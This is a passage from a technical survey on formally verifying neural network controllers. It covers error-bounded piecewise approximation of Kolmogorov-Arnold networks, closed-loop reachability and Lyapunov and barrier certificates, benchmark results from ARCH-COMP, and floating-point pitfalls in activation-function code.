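Schwartz and colleagues describe the verification of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) as relatively unexplored. Their method first uses interval propagation to find the range of inputs that each learned activation function can receive. It then replaces each function with joined straight segments plus an error bound, and runs a mixed-integer solver on the result. More segments reduce the error but make the solver's problem harder, so the method fixes the total number of segments and looks for the best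 way to use them.

**1. Find the best pieces for each curve.** The method divides the input range into a fine grid and uses dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from the solutions to smaller ones. Let $E(p,j)$ be the largest gap, measured at the grid points, between the curve and the straight line joining its values at points $p$ and $j$. The smallest possible error from point $p$ to the end of the range with at most $q$ pieces is

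$$V(p,q)=\min_{j>p}\,\max\bigl(E(p,j),\,V(j,q-1)\bigr).$$

The formula tries every end point $j$ for the first piece and combines it with the best solution for the rest. One run gives the smallest error for every number of pieces up to a chosen limit. For the curve $x^2$ between 0 and 1, the errors are:

| Pieces | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0278 | 0.0156 | 0.01 |

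**2. Work out how much each error matters.** Suppose the first curve in a chain has an error of 0.01. Its output is multiplied by a weight of 2 and enters a second curve whose slope never exceeds 3. The first error can then change the output by at most $0.01\times2\times3=0.06$. If the second curve has an error of 0.02, the total is at most 0.08. Schwartz and colleagues prove that the same reasoning works for a whole network:

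$$|\text{output error}|\;\le\;\sum_i S_i e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the error of curve $i$ and $S_i$ is its sensitivity, a number calculated from the weights and maximum slopes between that curve and the output.

The third step divides the budget of pieces among the curves. It picks one entry from each curve's error table to minimise the sum above while keeping the total number of pieces within the budget. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a packer chooses the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Suppose the output is $x_1^2+8x_2^2$, with both inputs between 0 and 1 and a budget of six pieces. Giving each curve three pieces produces an error of $9\times0.0278=0.25$. The best split gives two to the first curve and four to the second, for an error of $0.0625+8\times0.0156=0.1875$. The general knapsack problem is NP-hard, but dynamic programming can solve this version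 quickly because the piece counts are small whole numbers.

**4. Rewrite the pieces as ReLUs.** Let the pieces meet at $z_1,\dots,z_{k-1}$, with slopes $m_0,\dots,m_{k-1}$ and value $y_1$ at $z_1$. Then the approximation is

$$\hat\varphi(z)=y_1-m_0\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1-z)+m_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-z_1)+\sum_{j=2}^{k-1}(m_j-m_{j-1})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-z_j).$$

Each term in the sum changes the slope at one joint. The two-piece version of $x^2$, for example, is $0.25-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-z)+1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-0.5)$.

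**5. Solve for the output range.** The solver receives the ReLU network in the mixed-integer form described in the previous section, with one extra variable per curve that can take any value between $-e_i$ and $e_i$. It finds the smallest and largest possible outputs.

The sensitivities affect only how the method allocates the pieces, so a poor estimate of them widens the output range without making it wrong. But if any error $e_i$ is too small, the true output may lie outside the reported range.

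### Results on trained KANs

Schwartz and colleagues tested their method on KANs built from radial basis functions. Most approximate known mathematical functions, but one predicts the weather and another predicts a knee angle at five successive time steps from 50 prosthetic sensor readings. They compared their method with uniform allocation, which gives every curve the same number of pieces but still places them by dynamic programming. The table shows the width of the proved output range when every input is within 0.01 of zero and each curve has five pieces on average. A smaller width is better.

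| Network | Curves | Intervals | Uniform allocation | Optimised allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessel function | 1 | 1.046 | 1.046 | 1.046 |
| Product of two numbers | 6 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| Spherical harmonic | 14 | 3.722 | 3.722 | 2.573 |
| Function of 100 inputs | 101 | 0.260 | 0.259 | 0.235 |
| Prosthetic knee | 452 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| Weather | 2,784 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.511 |

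Optimised allocation gave the narrowest range on ten of the 13 networks with results, tied on one and gave the widest on two. One of those two is the prosthetic network, the only medical example. Its optimised range is wider than the interval bounds and about 6% wider than the uniform range, although Schwartz and colleagues describe their ranges as consistently narrower than those from uniform allocation. The optimised range was also the widest for inputs within 0.1 of zero, at 1.018 compared with 1.009 for intervals and 0.989 for uniform allocation. This is probably because the method minimises an estimate based on each curve's maximum slope, which may be far from the slope at those inputs. All these ranges are valid if the errors $e_i$ are correct, so a verifier can keep the narrowest.

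All three methods gave very loose bounds on some networks. If two numbers are within 0.01 of zero, their product is within 0.0001 of zero, so a network that has learned to multiply should have an output range about 0.0002 wide. The proved widths were above 0.9. The Bessel function changes by only about 0.01 over the tested inputs, but the proved width was 1.046. Most of the proved width must therefore come from approximation error, which the interval results apparently also include. The method approximates each curve once, over its whole input range, and applies the largest error to every query. Engineers can then reuse the approximation, but it suits wide input ranges better than narrow ones. For a narrow range, they could fit new pieces to the part of each curve that the network uses there.

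Run times were similar for uniform and optimised allocation because both give the solver the same number of pieces. Finding the best allocation took longer than solving on the smallest networks, but took a negligible share of the time on the three largest. A fourteenth network, which predicts power flows and has 6,656 curves, was too large for either method. The solver reached its 1,000-second limit with all but the smallest numbers of pieces.

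### The error between grid points

The software of Schwartz and colleagues samples each curve at 1,000 points and measures the approximation error only there. Between two points, the error could be larger. They prove that adding

$$(c_{\max}+\varphi'_{\max})\,\Delta$$

to the measured error is enough, where $\Delta$ is the distance between grid points and the other two terms are the steepest slopes of the straight pieces and of the curve. But they did not implement this correction, because it was negligible in the cases they examined by hand.

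The correction given by the formula may not be negligible. It is about 0.004 for a curve with inputs from −1 to 1 and slopes of at most 1. In the prosthetic network, 436 curves feed each output. If every correction reached the output at full size, the total would be about 1.7 in each direction, more than the whole reported range.

A sharper formula supports their judgement. The straight pieces meet only at grid points, so the approximation is a single straight line between neighbouring points. If the curve's second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size, the curve stays within $M\Delta^2/8$ of the line joining its own values at those points, so the added error is at most that amount. With $M=10$ and the same grid, this is about 0.000005 per curve, or 0.002 for all 436.

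The omission still matters for certification because, without a correction, the software is not sound and its published ranges are careful estimates rather than proofs. Inspecting some curves manually doesn't establish anything about the others. The correction looks simple, because the second derivative of a sum of bell curves is easy to bound, but someone has to add it to the software and rerun the analysis before presenting the result as a proof.

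### Monotone KANs

A function is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others held fixed, either never lowers the output or never raises it. If a network is monotone in every input, two evaluations give its exact range over a box. Suppose a controller never reduces an insulin dose when glucose rises and never increases it when the amount of insulin already active rises. The largest dose then occurs at the highest glucose and the least active insulin, and the smallest dose at the lowest glucose and the most active insulin. If the network is monotone in only some inputs, the verifier can fix those at the appropriate ends of their ranges and search over the rest.

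Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, in *MonoKAN*, guarantee this property by restricting the coefficients. They use cubic Hermite splines, which store a value and a slope at each knot. For an increasing piece, let $d$ be the slope of the straight line between its ends, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the slopes of the spline there. The piece never decreases if

$$m_1\ge0,\qquad m_2\ge0,\qquad \left(\frac{m_1}{d}\right)^2+\left(\frac{m_2}{d}\right)^2\le9.$$

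Suppose a piece equals 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, so that $d=1$. If both end slopes are 4, the sum is 32 and the condition fails. The curve does dip, from 0.556 at $x=1/3$ to 0.444 at $x=2/3$. A piece with end slopes of 3 also fails the condition but never decreases, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

Sums and compositions of increasing functions are also increasing, so the whole network is monotone if every curve along the relevant paths is increasing and no weight along them is negative. During training, the software resets any coefficient that breaks a condition to a permitted value. It also extends each spline in a straight line beyond the grid, so the guarantee covers all inputs.

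Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, criticise this adjustment step and propose a design that doesn't need it. A B-spline never decreases if each coefficient is at least as large as the one before, because its slope is a B-spline whose coefficients are proportional to the differences between consecutive coefficients. Their network stores each coefficient as the previous one plus $e^\omega$, which is positive for any number $\omega$. They also replace SiLU, which decreases for some inputs, with ReLU. The difference in training matters little to a certifier, who can check the final coefficients of either network. The grid matters more, because Krasnov and colleagues define their layers for inputs between −1 and 1, and an ordinary B-spline drops to zero beyond its last knots. A certifier should therefore also check that hidden values stay inside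 the grid.

The monotonicity restriction doesn't have to reduce accuracy when the data are monotone. Polo-Molina and colleagues trained four KANs to assess job candidates from two test scores, and all four, constrained or not, reached 85% accuracy on new data. But many controllers can't be monotone. A collision-avoidance system may need to turn left for traffic on one side and right for traffic on the other, then return to its course once the traffic has passed.

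### Replacing learned curves with formulas

Liu and colleagues promote KANs partly because people can recognise familiar functions in the learned curves. If a curve looks like a sine, an engineer can choose the form $a\sin(bx+c)+d$ and fit the four constants to sample points. Doing this for every curve turns the network into a readable formula.

Even when a formula fits a learned spline well, a proof about one carries over to the other only with a bound on the difference between them, as with the two versions of GELU. The spline in the earlier example, $3x(1-x)(1-2x)$, looks much like $0.29\sin(2\pi x)$ between 0 and 1. The sine accounts for 98% of the spline's variation, a fit that many engineers would accept, but near $x=0.09$ the two differ by 0.046, about 16% of the spline's maximum height.

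Sampling and a limit on the slope can together give the bound. The spline's slope never exceeds 3 in size and the sine's never exceeds 1.83, so their difference changes by at most 4.83 per unit of $x$. With sample points 0.001 apart, every $x$ lies within 0.0005 of one of them, which adds at most 0.0025 to the largest sampled difference. The two functions therefore differ by less than 0.049 everywhere between 0 and 1. The sensitivity formula of Schwartz and colleagues can then combine such errors across the network, as long as the hidden values stay in the intervals where the error bounds hold. The formula applies to splines because its proof doesn't require the replacement functions to be made of straight pieces.

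Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim fitted polynomials to GELU and found that the fit holds only on a limited interval, which is wider for degree 8 than for degree 3. They also found that a Fourier function can match GELU's values well while its slope oscillates. A proof that uses the controller's slope, as many stability proofs do, would therefore need a separate error bound for the slope.

A claim that the formula describes the real process, and not only the network, needs different evidence. In *Draining Fictitious Knots*, Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026) start from a proved bound on the gap between a spline and the function it should have learned, assuming that the function's higher derivatives are bounded. For a single curve, the error bound shrinks near the training data and grows away from them, as it should. For a network with two inputs and five chosen training points, it shrinks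 at all 25 combinations of their coordinates, although only five of those have data. With their correction, the estimated uncertainty grew with distance from the data at 98% or more of test points, up from about 85%, but they describe the correction as a practical heuristic.

Engineers can deploy the formula itself, as with the algebraic substitute for tanh, so that they don't need to establish how closely it matches the network. They would have to repeat their performance tests, because the formula is a different controller from the one they trained.

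## When does a proof about the network show that the controlled system is safe?

A controller's commands change the measurements it receives next, so a proof about single commands says little about behaviour over time. The plant, which is the physical system under control, matters as much as the network. Here is a plant with one state variable $x$, the deviation from a target. It drifts away from the target unless the controller pushes back:

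$$\dot x=0.5x+u, \qquad u=-\tanh(x),$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of $x$ per second. If the controller updates every 0.1 seconds, a simple approximation gives

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+0.1\,(0.5x_k+u_k)=1.05x_k-0.1\tanh(x_k).$$

Detailleur and colleagues use the same two coefficients for one state of a test system.

It is easy to prove that, for every $x$, this controller pushes towards the target and its command never exceeds 1 in size. But a state that starts at $x=2.5$ moves away from the target, to 2.526 after one step and about 3.4 after 20. Beyond $x=2$ the drift is stronger than any command the controller can give. With this tanh, the state returns to the target only if it starts within about 1.915 of it, the distance at which $0.5x=\tanh x$. That limit can't be calculated from the network alone, because the $0.5x$ term comes from the plant.

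### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a controlled system can enter from a given set of starting states. If $\Phi$ is the map from one state to the next, with the controller included, the exact reachable sets are

$$R_{k+1}=\Phi(R_k)=\{\Phi(x): x\in R_k\}.$$

A tool can seldom compute these sets exactly, so it uses bounds on the network and the plant to compute a larger set, or enclosure, $\hat R_k$ at each step. If $\hat R_k$ contains every reachable state at step $k$, and $\hat R_{k+1}$ contains everything that $\Phi$ can produce from $\hat R_k$, then $\hat R_{k+1}$ contains every reachable state at step $k+1$. The system is safe up to the last step if no enclosure contains an unsafe state. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the tool must show that an enclosure lies inside the goal. If an enclosure contains an unsafe state, the result is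 inconclusive, because the real system may never reach that state.

Suppose the example starts anywhere between −1 and 1. The simplest method bounds $1.05x$ and $0.1\tanh x$ separately and subtracts the intervals:

| Step | True range | Separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.974 | ±1.126 |
| 3 | ±0.921 | ±1.412 |
| 6 | ±0.841 | ±1.923 |
| 10 | ±0.736 | ±2.757 |

Every real trajectory approaches the target, but by step 6 the enclosure includes states from which the controller could not recover. This happens because subtracting the intervals pairs a large $x$ with the command for a small $x$. The tangent lines for tanh bound the command in terms of $x$, which preserves the dependence between them. Here they give the true range at every step, apart from rounding.

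With several state variables, some error usually remains. If each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies existing errors by at most $L$, the total error obeys

$$e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=1.05$, the bound is 0.33 after 20 steps and 26 after 100. For $L=0.95$, it never exceeds 0.2. The shape of the enclosure also matters, because axis-aligned boxes widen at every step if the plant rotates the set of states, just as plain intervals widen from layer to layer in a network.

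### Verisig turns a neuron into a differential equation

Tools for following sets through differential equations existed long before neural controllers became common. In 2018, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found a way to give them a neural network. Their paper, *Verisig*, uses the fact that sigmoid and tanh each satisfy a simple differential equation:

$$\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma), \qquad \tanh'=1-\tanh^2.$$

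Neither right-hand side contains an exponential. To evaluate a sigmoid neuron with pre-activation $z$, define $g(t)=\sigma(tz)$, where $t$ is an artificial time. Then

$$\dot g=z\,g(1-g), \qquad g(0)=\tfrac12, \qquad g(1)=\sigma(z).$$

A tool that follows $g$ from $t=0$ to $t=1$ therefore computes the neuron's output. For $z=2$, $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.881. If $z$ can be anything from 1 to 2, the tool follows all the curves together and ends with a set that contains every value from 0.731 to 0.881. For tanh, the equation is $\dot g=z(1-g^2)$ and $g$ starts at 0.

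The whole network becomes a hybrid system, which is a model that follows differential equations within each of several modes and can jump between modes. Each layer is one mode:

1. On entering the mode, compute every neuron's pre-activation $z$ from the previous layer, set every $g$ to ½ and set $t$ to 0.
2. Follow the equations until $t=1$.
3. Jump to the next layer, or pass the output to the plant if this was the last one.

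Successive layers reuse the same variables, so a network with $N$ neurons per layer needs about $2N$ variables at any depth. Verisig performs only the translation, which introduces no error. Flow\*, an existing tool that uses Taylor models, then computes the reachable set of the network and plant together.

The researchers tried this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. It earned 100 points for reaching the top, minus a penalty for the force it used, and had to score at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. Flow\* couldn't handle the whole range at once because the controller acts very differently at the two ends, so they divided the range into 13 parts. They proved that the controller met the requirement in 12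 of them, which took about three hours in total. The proof failed between −0.6 and −0.59, and a simulation from −0.6 then scored 88. The usual test for this exercise, an average of 90 over 100 random starts, could easily have missed this failure.

Their other controller, with two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons, flew a simulated quadrotor along a planned path. They proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of the path for 30 steps, from any start in a square 10 centimetres wide. This took 16 separate proofs and about seven and a half hours.

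When verifying networks alone, Verisig's run times grew linearly with the number of layers, while those of a mixed-integer method with similar accuracy grew exponentially. The Verisig researchers reported no large approximation errors in their experiments, but a survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), says that this approach and others of its time often suffered from significant approximation errors.

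### What current tools can prove

Most later tools bound the network directly and use differential-equation methods only for the plant. The annual ARCH-COMP event compares them on shared problems and identical hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's lines for the network with Taylor models for the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but passes zonotopes, a kind of symmetric polytope, through the network. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which describe a set by polynomials in variables that range from −1 to 1. Because coordinates can share these variables, the description records which values occur together. The fourth tool, immrax, is the fastest on some problems but assumes a different kind of feedback.

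The table shows results for the benchmarks with known smooth hidden layers, and for the airplane.

| Benchmark | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 × 20, sigmoid | proved, 4.7 s | proved, 7.1 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 3 × 64, sigmoid | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor altitude | 3 × 64, sigmoid | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
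| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256, tanh | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Airplane | not given | violation, 6.8 s | violation, 6.1 s | violation, 1.9 s |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller has 192 neurons, twice as many as the European Space Agency's spacecraft controllers. It must reach a narrow band of altitudes within five seconds. CROWN-Reach proved that it does by dividing the set of starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each direction. For the airplane, one trajectory that violated the safety requirement was enough to show that the system was unsafe. CORA and JuliaReach computed bounds proved to contain that trajectory, because an ordinary simulation has rounding and time-step errors.

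In the docking problem, one spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed below a limit that depends on distance. The controller seems to behave well in simulation, but CORA's enclosure of possible states "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit, but the small safety margin probably contributes too. At the nearest starting position, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest starting speed is 0.396, so even a 2% overestimate of that speed exceeds the limit. JuliaReach completed the proof after the range of starting velocities was halved.

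A cart that balances a pole was also hard to verify. Its controller updates every 0.02 seconds and the requirement covers ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA was the only tool to prove the requirement, and only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in every direction.

Sasaki and colleagues found that essentially the same problems were solved as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several of them. They describe the networks as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Many real controllers are no larger, so for these the length of the run and the width of the starting set look like more serious obstacles than network size.

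One source of error is the Taylor polynomial. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that a Taylor polynomial of any degree works only on sets up to a certain width. The limit comes from points in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. For tanh, the nearest are at $\pm i\pi/2$, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for $|x|<1.571$. A Chebyshev polynomial has no such limit because it fits the function over the whole interval instead of at one point. For the function $1/(1+25x^2)$ between −1 and 1, the degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times the true width, while the Chebyshev one is 1.3 times. In closed loops, switching to Chebyshev polynomials was enough to turn some "unknown" results into proofs. The switch gives no advantage if the plant and controller are already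 polynomial.

Choosing a method also involves weighing accuracy against speed. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) encloses tanh between quadratic constraints. On random tanh networks without a controlled system, CORA's output ranges were 10% to 36% wider than this method's, but CORA took at most 0.13 seconds per network.

### Lyapunov functions

Reachability analysis normally covers a limited time, but in the example a single step covers all future time. The interval from −1 to 1 maps into the interval from −0.974 to 0.974, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 always stays there. A certificate generalises this argument. It is a function whose properties, checked once over a region, imply something about every later step.

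A Lyapunov function $V$ acts like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step:

$$V(\Phi(x))<V(x)\quad\text{for every } x\ne0 \text{ in the region}.$$

In the example, $V(x)=x^2$ works. It decreases exactly when $0.05|x|<0.1\tanh|x|$, which is true for every nonzero $x$ within 1.915 of the target. All of those states therefore converge to the target, which is a stronger conclusion than any finite number of enclosures could give.

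Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, check this condition with the verifier described earlier. They combine the plant, the controller and $V$ into one large formula and apply branch and bound to the region of states. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of subregions at once. At the target itself both sides of the condition are zero, which is an exact tie, so they allow a small tolerance. One of their examples requires

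$$V(\Phi(x))<0.9\,V(x)+10^{-6}.$$

If the state stays in the region, this forces $V$ down to about $10^{-5}$ but doesn't show that $V$ ever reaches zero. That is close enough for most controllers. For the others, a separate argument has to show that $V$ falls the rest of the way to zero.

Sum-of-squares programming avoids splitting and can, in principle, handle the target exactly. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares, such as $(x-y)^2+(2y)^2$, can never be negative, and an optimisation program can search for such a form. Detailleur and colleagues write every neuron as polynomial constraints, add the plant's equations, and search for a $V$ whose decrease is a sum of squares under those constraints. For the algebraic functions they use in place of tanh and softplus, the constraints describe the network exactly, so the method avoids the error that linear relaxation introduces.

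They give two examples:

- **A weight on a spring.** The damping force follows the tanh substitute, and the controller consists of two neurons with the softplus substitute. They proved that the weight settles at its resting position from every starting state.
- **A plant that no controller can always save.** One of its two states follows the equation at the start of this section, with commands limited to 1, so a deviation of 2 or more is beyond recovery. The controller has two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons, plus two more to limit the command, and imitates model predictive control. They proved that it settles from a region that includes some states the original controller could not handle.

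The only trained network in these examples uses ReLU, and the smooth controller has two neurons. The examples show that the method works, but not that it scales to a hundred tanh neurons. In general, deciding whether a system settles is NP-hard, even with a single neuron in the loop.

Detailleur and colleagues also show how a local proof can go wrong. In the system $x_{k+1}=2x_k$, any nonzero state moves away from zero. Yet the function $V(x)=\tfrac15(x^2-4)^2$ is never negative, and it decreases at every step that starts between −½ and ½, except at zero. It decreases because $V$ has a peak at zero instead of a minimum, so its value falls as the state moves away. A valid proof must also show that $V$ is lowest at the target, or that the state never leaves the region.

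Rounding is another weakness. The $V$ printed for the spring contains linear terms, with coefficients of around $10^{-7}$, left over from the numerical solver. They make $V$ slightly negative within about $10^{-10}$ of the target, so it isn't quite a Lyapunov function. The error is probably harmless and easy to fix, but the result isn't a proof until it is fixed.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function $B$ proves that a system stays safe without proving that it settles. It is negative at every unsafe state, and the system must never cross from $B\ge0$ to $B<0$. For a plant $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, a sufficient condition wherever $B(x)\ge0$ is

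$$\nabla B(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)+\alpha B(x)\ge0, \qquad \alpha>0.$$

The first term is the rate at which $B$ changes. The condition requires that $B$ not be decreasing where $B=0$. With $B(x)=1-x^2$ and the tanh controller from the example, $B$ increases at a rate of 0.52 at both edges, so the state cannot leave the interval.

Vertovec and colleagues train tanh networks to act as $B$ for plants with two to four state variables. As described earlier, the proofs for these networks took from 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes and may depend on a faulty bound for tanh.

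The network in these proofs is the certificate, not the controller. The condition they verify is that *some* allowed command keeps the system safe, but the trained controller may not choose that command. In the example, $B(x)=1.95^2-x^2$ meets the condition because a command of −1 is just strong enough to hold the state at 1.95. But the tanh controller gives only −0.960 there, and the state drifts out. To prove something about a particular controller, the engineer has to put that controller's command into the condition or add a run-time monitor that replaces unsafe commands. Four of the six test plants have no command, so this problem doesn't arise for them.

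### What the proofs assume

All these methods start from equations for the plant and treat them as true.

| Work | Plant | Measurements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verisig* | Known equations, possibly with several modes | An exact function of the state | Continuous or in steps |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Known equations, one with a small disturbance | The exact state | Mostly a continuous plant with periodic commands |
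| Xie and Alanwar | A known formula for each step | The exact state | Sampling instants only |
| Detailleur and colleagues | Known polynomials | The exact state | Steps |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Known equations, linear in the command | The exact state | Continuous |

A digital controller holds each command until the next update, so safety can depend on the update interval. If the tanh controller updated every 3 seconds instead of every 0.1 seconds, a deviation of 0.1 would become −0.25, then 0.58, then −1.04, and the state would never settle. For a single pendulum in ARCH-COMP, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the requirement with updates every 0.05 seconds, while immrax, which assumes that the command changes continuously, found a violation. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems. Proofs about discrete time steps also don't cover what happens between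 them. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge this and explain how to add one bound for the time-step error and another for the moments between samples.

The proofs in the table all assume that the controller receives a measurement without noise. Adding noise is straightforward. The controller receives $x+e$ instead of $x$, and the proof must hold for every error $e$ within stated limits. In the example, the state still stays in the interval from −1 to 1 if the sensor is wrong by up to 0.45, but it can leave if the error is larger. To use a bound like this, engineers need the sensor's worst-case error, but data sheets often give a typical error instead.

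**The plant model.** Small errors in this model can make the proof's conclusion false for the real system. If the growth factor in the example is really 1.08 instead of 1.05, a state that starts at 1 moves to 1.004 and keeps going, although the proof had ruled out its ever leaving. The usual remedy is to replace each uncertain number with a range and prove the requirement for every value in the range. The proof must also allow for any change in those values during a run. One ARCH-COMP benchmark, a simple vehicle, includes a small bounded disturbance. JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover a disturbance that varies during the run.

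In flight, the weakest assumption is usually about forces and people. Engineers can weigh an aircraft, measure its inertia and fit several copies of a sensor, but it is much harder to write an equation with a guaranteed error bound for the aerodynamic forces near a stall or with ice on the wings. The ARCH-COMP airplane benchmark doesn't model these forces separately. Its mass, moments of inertia and gravity all equal 1, and the controller commands the total force directly, with the aerodynamics already included. Results on this benchmark therefore help evaluate the verification tools but provide almost no evidence about a real aircraft.

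The pilot's response can affect safety just as much. In another benchmark, ReLU networks advise a pilot how to avoid a second aircraft, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second avoids a near collision if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. With the same networks, both tools found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst acceleration.

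In physiology, the plant model is by far the weakest assumption. No one can derive a patient's equations from a design drawing, and their parameters differ between people and change within a day. Patients' responses to the same dose of insulin vary severalfold, whereas the proof in the example fails once the plant responds 35% less strongly to commands than the model predicts. Proving safety over a range of parameters helps, but it covers only the variation that the equations can express, and illness or exercise may have effects that they omit. None of the 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks is medical, so the competition provides no evidence of how well current tools would work on such wide ranges.

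## Does the proof hold for the code that runs?

The proofs described so far treat every number in the network as exact. A real computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. Most neural network software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which carry 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. If the result of an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division is neither too large nor too close to zero for this format, the computer returns

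$$\mathrm{fl}(a\circ b)=(a\circ b)(1+\delta),\qquad |\delta|\le u=2^{-24}\approx0.00000006.$$

One such error rarely matters, but a badly chosen formula can turn it into a large one.

### A textbook formula that fails

The formula $(e^{2x}-1)/(e^{2x}+1)$ equals tanh for every real number $x$. In 32-bit arithmetic, it fails for both large and small inputs:

- **Large inputs.** The largest 32-bit number is about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so $e^{2x}$ overflows to infinity when $x$ exceeds about 44.4. The computer then divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, which stands for "not a number".
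- **Small inputs.** Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.00000012 apart. For $x=0.00000001$, the exponential is 1.00000002, which rounds to 1, so the formula returns zero. For $x=0.0000001$, it returns a value 19% too high.

The failure for large inputs is the more dangerous one. In the two-tanh network from the introduction, the first pre-activation is $2000x-1008$, which exceeds 44.4 once $x$ passes 0.526. With the textbook formula, the network would return NaN for nearly half of its inputs, even though the proof that its output always stays above −0.5 needed only a single split. A NaN can also pass a safety check that tests whether the command exceeds its limit, because every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false.

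This version in the C programming language avoids both problems:

```c
float safe_tanh(float x) {
    float t = expm1f(-2.0f * fabsf(x));
    return copysignf(-t / (t + 2.0f), x);
}
```

The library function `expm1f` computes $e^y-1$ directly, which preserves the digits that the textbook formula loses near zero. Its input here is never positive, so the exponential can't overflow. For large $x$, $t$ is −1 and the result is 1. For $x=0.00000001$, $t$ is −0.00000002 and the result is correctly 0.00000001. The last step restores the sign of $x$.

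If `expm1f` has a relative error of at most $2u$, the division can double that error, and rounding in the addition and division can each add at most $u$. The total relative error is then at most about $6u$, or 0.00000036. If `expm1f` also never returns less than −1, the result never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so a rudder command of $30\tanh(z)$ stays within 30 degrees even after rounding.

### Which properties hold in the code?

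*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, published in October 2025, tests 57 properties of ten activation functions written in C. The properties come from facts about the exact mathematical functions. The researchers checked them by brute force over the possible 32-bit inputs and found that 44 hold and 13 fail in the C code.

| Kind of property | Number tested | How rounding can break it |
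|---|---|---|
| The curve stays on one side of a line | 22 | The output rounds across the line |
| The function never decreases | 10 | Two parts of the formula round differently |
| The slope stays within a limit | 14 | The output jumps between neighbouring inputs |
| The curve is symmetric | 7 | The two halves round differently |
| An inverse function recovers the input | 4 | Several inputs round to the same output |

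The paper explains one of the 13 failures in detail and gives only a total for the rest. The example is softsign, $x/(1+|x|)$, an S-shaped function that can be calculated without computing an exponential. In exact arithmetic, softsign never decreases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at $x=15$ to 0.93749994 at $x=15.00000286$. This happens because 32-bit numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, so $1+|x|$ rounds up from 16.00000286 to 16.00000381. The denominator then grows by more than the numerator, which lowers the quotient.

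Rounding causes more visible failures when the code computes an inverse. In single precision, $\tanh(10)$ is so close to 1 that it rounds to 1, and applying the inverse of tanh to that result gives infinity instead of 10.

Code can exceed a slope limit by a large factor even if every output is as accurate as the format allows. The slope of sigmoid never exceeds 0.25. Near $x=0.001$, neighbouring inputs are $2^{-33}$ apart, but the outputs lie just above 0.5, where neighbouring numbers are $2^{-24}$ apart. The output therefore stays constant over many inputs and then jumps, with a slope of 512 between the neighbouring inputs at each jump. A stability proof that uses a slope limit has to apply it to the exact function rather than to the code, and account for rounding separately.

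### Can software verifiers check the code directly?

A software verifier analyses a program, including its rounding, rather than an idealised network. The same study ran eight of these tools on 912 C programs that already had expected answers. The programs ranged from single functions to whole networks, and each run was limited to 15 minutes of processor time.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Undecided | Correct, of 57 activation properties | Wrong, of 57 |
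|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 | 23 | 33 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 | 27 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 | 19 | 36 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 | 11 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 | 10 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 | 8 | 4 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 | 12 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 | 4 | 0 |

Of all the answers, 11% were correct, 3% were wrong and 86% were undecided. PeSCo's ten wrong answers are the most serious, because they classified faulty programs as safe. The other 215 wrong answers were false alarms.

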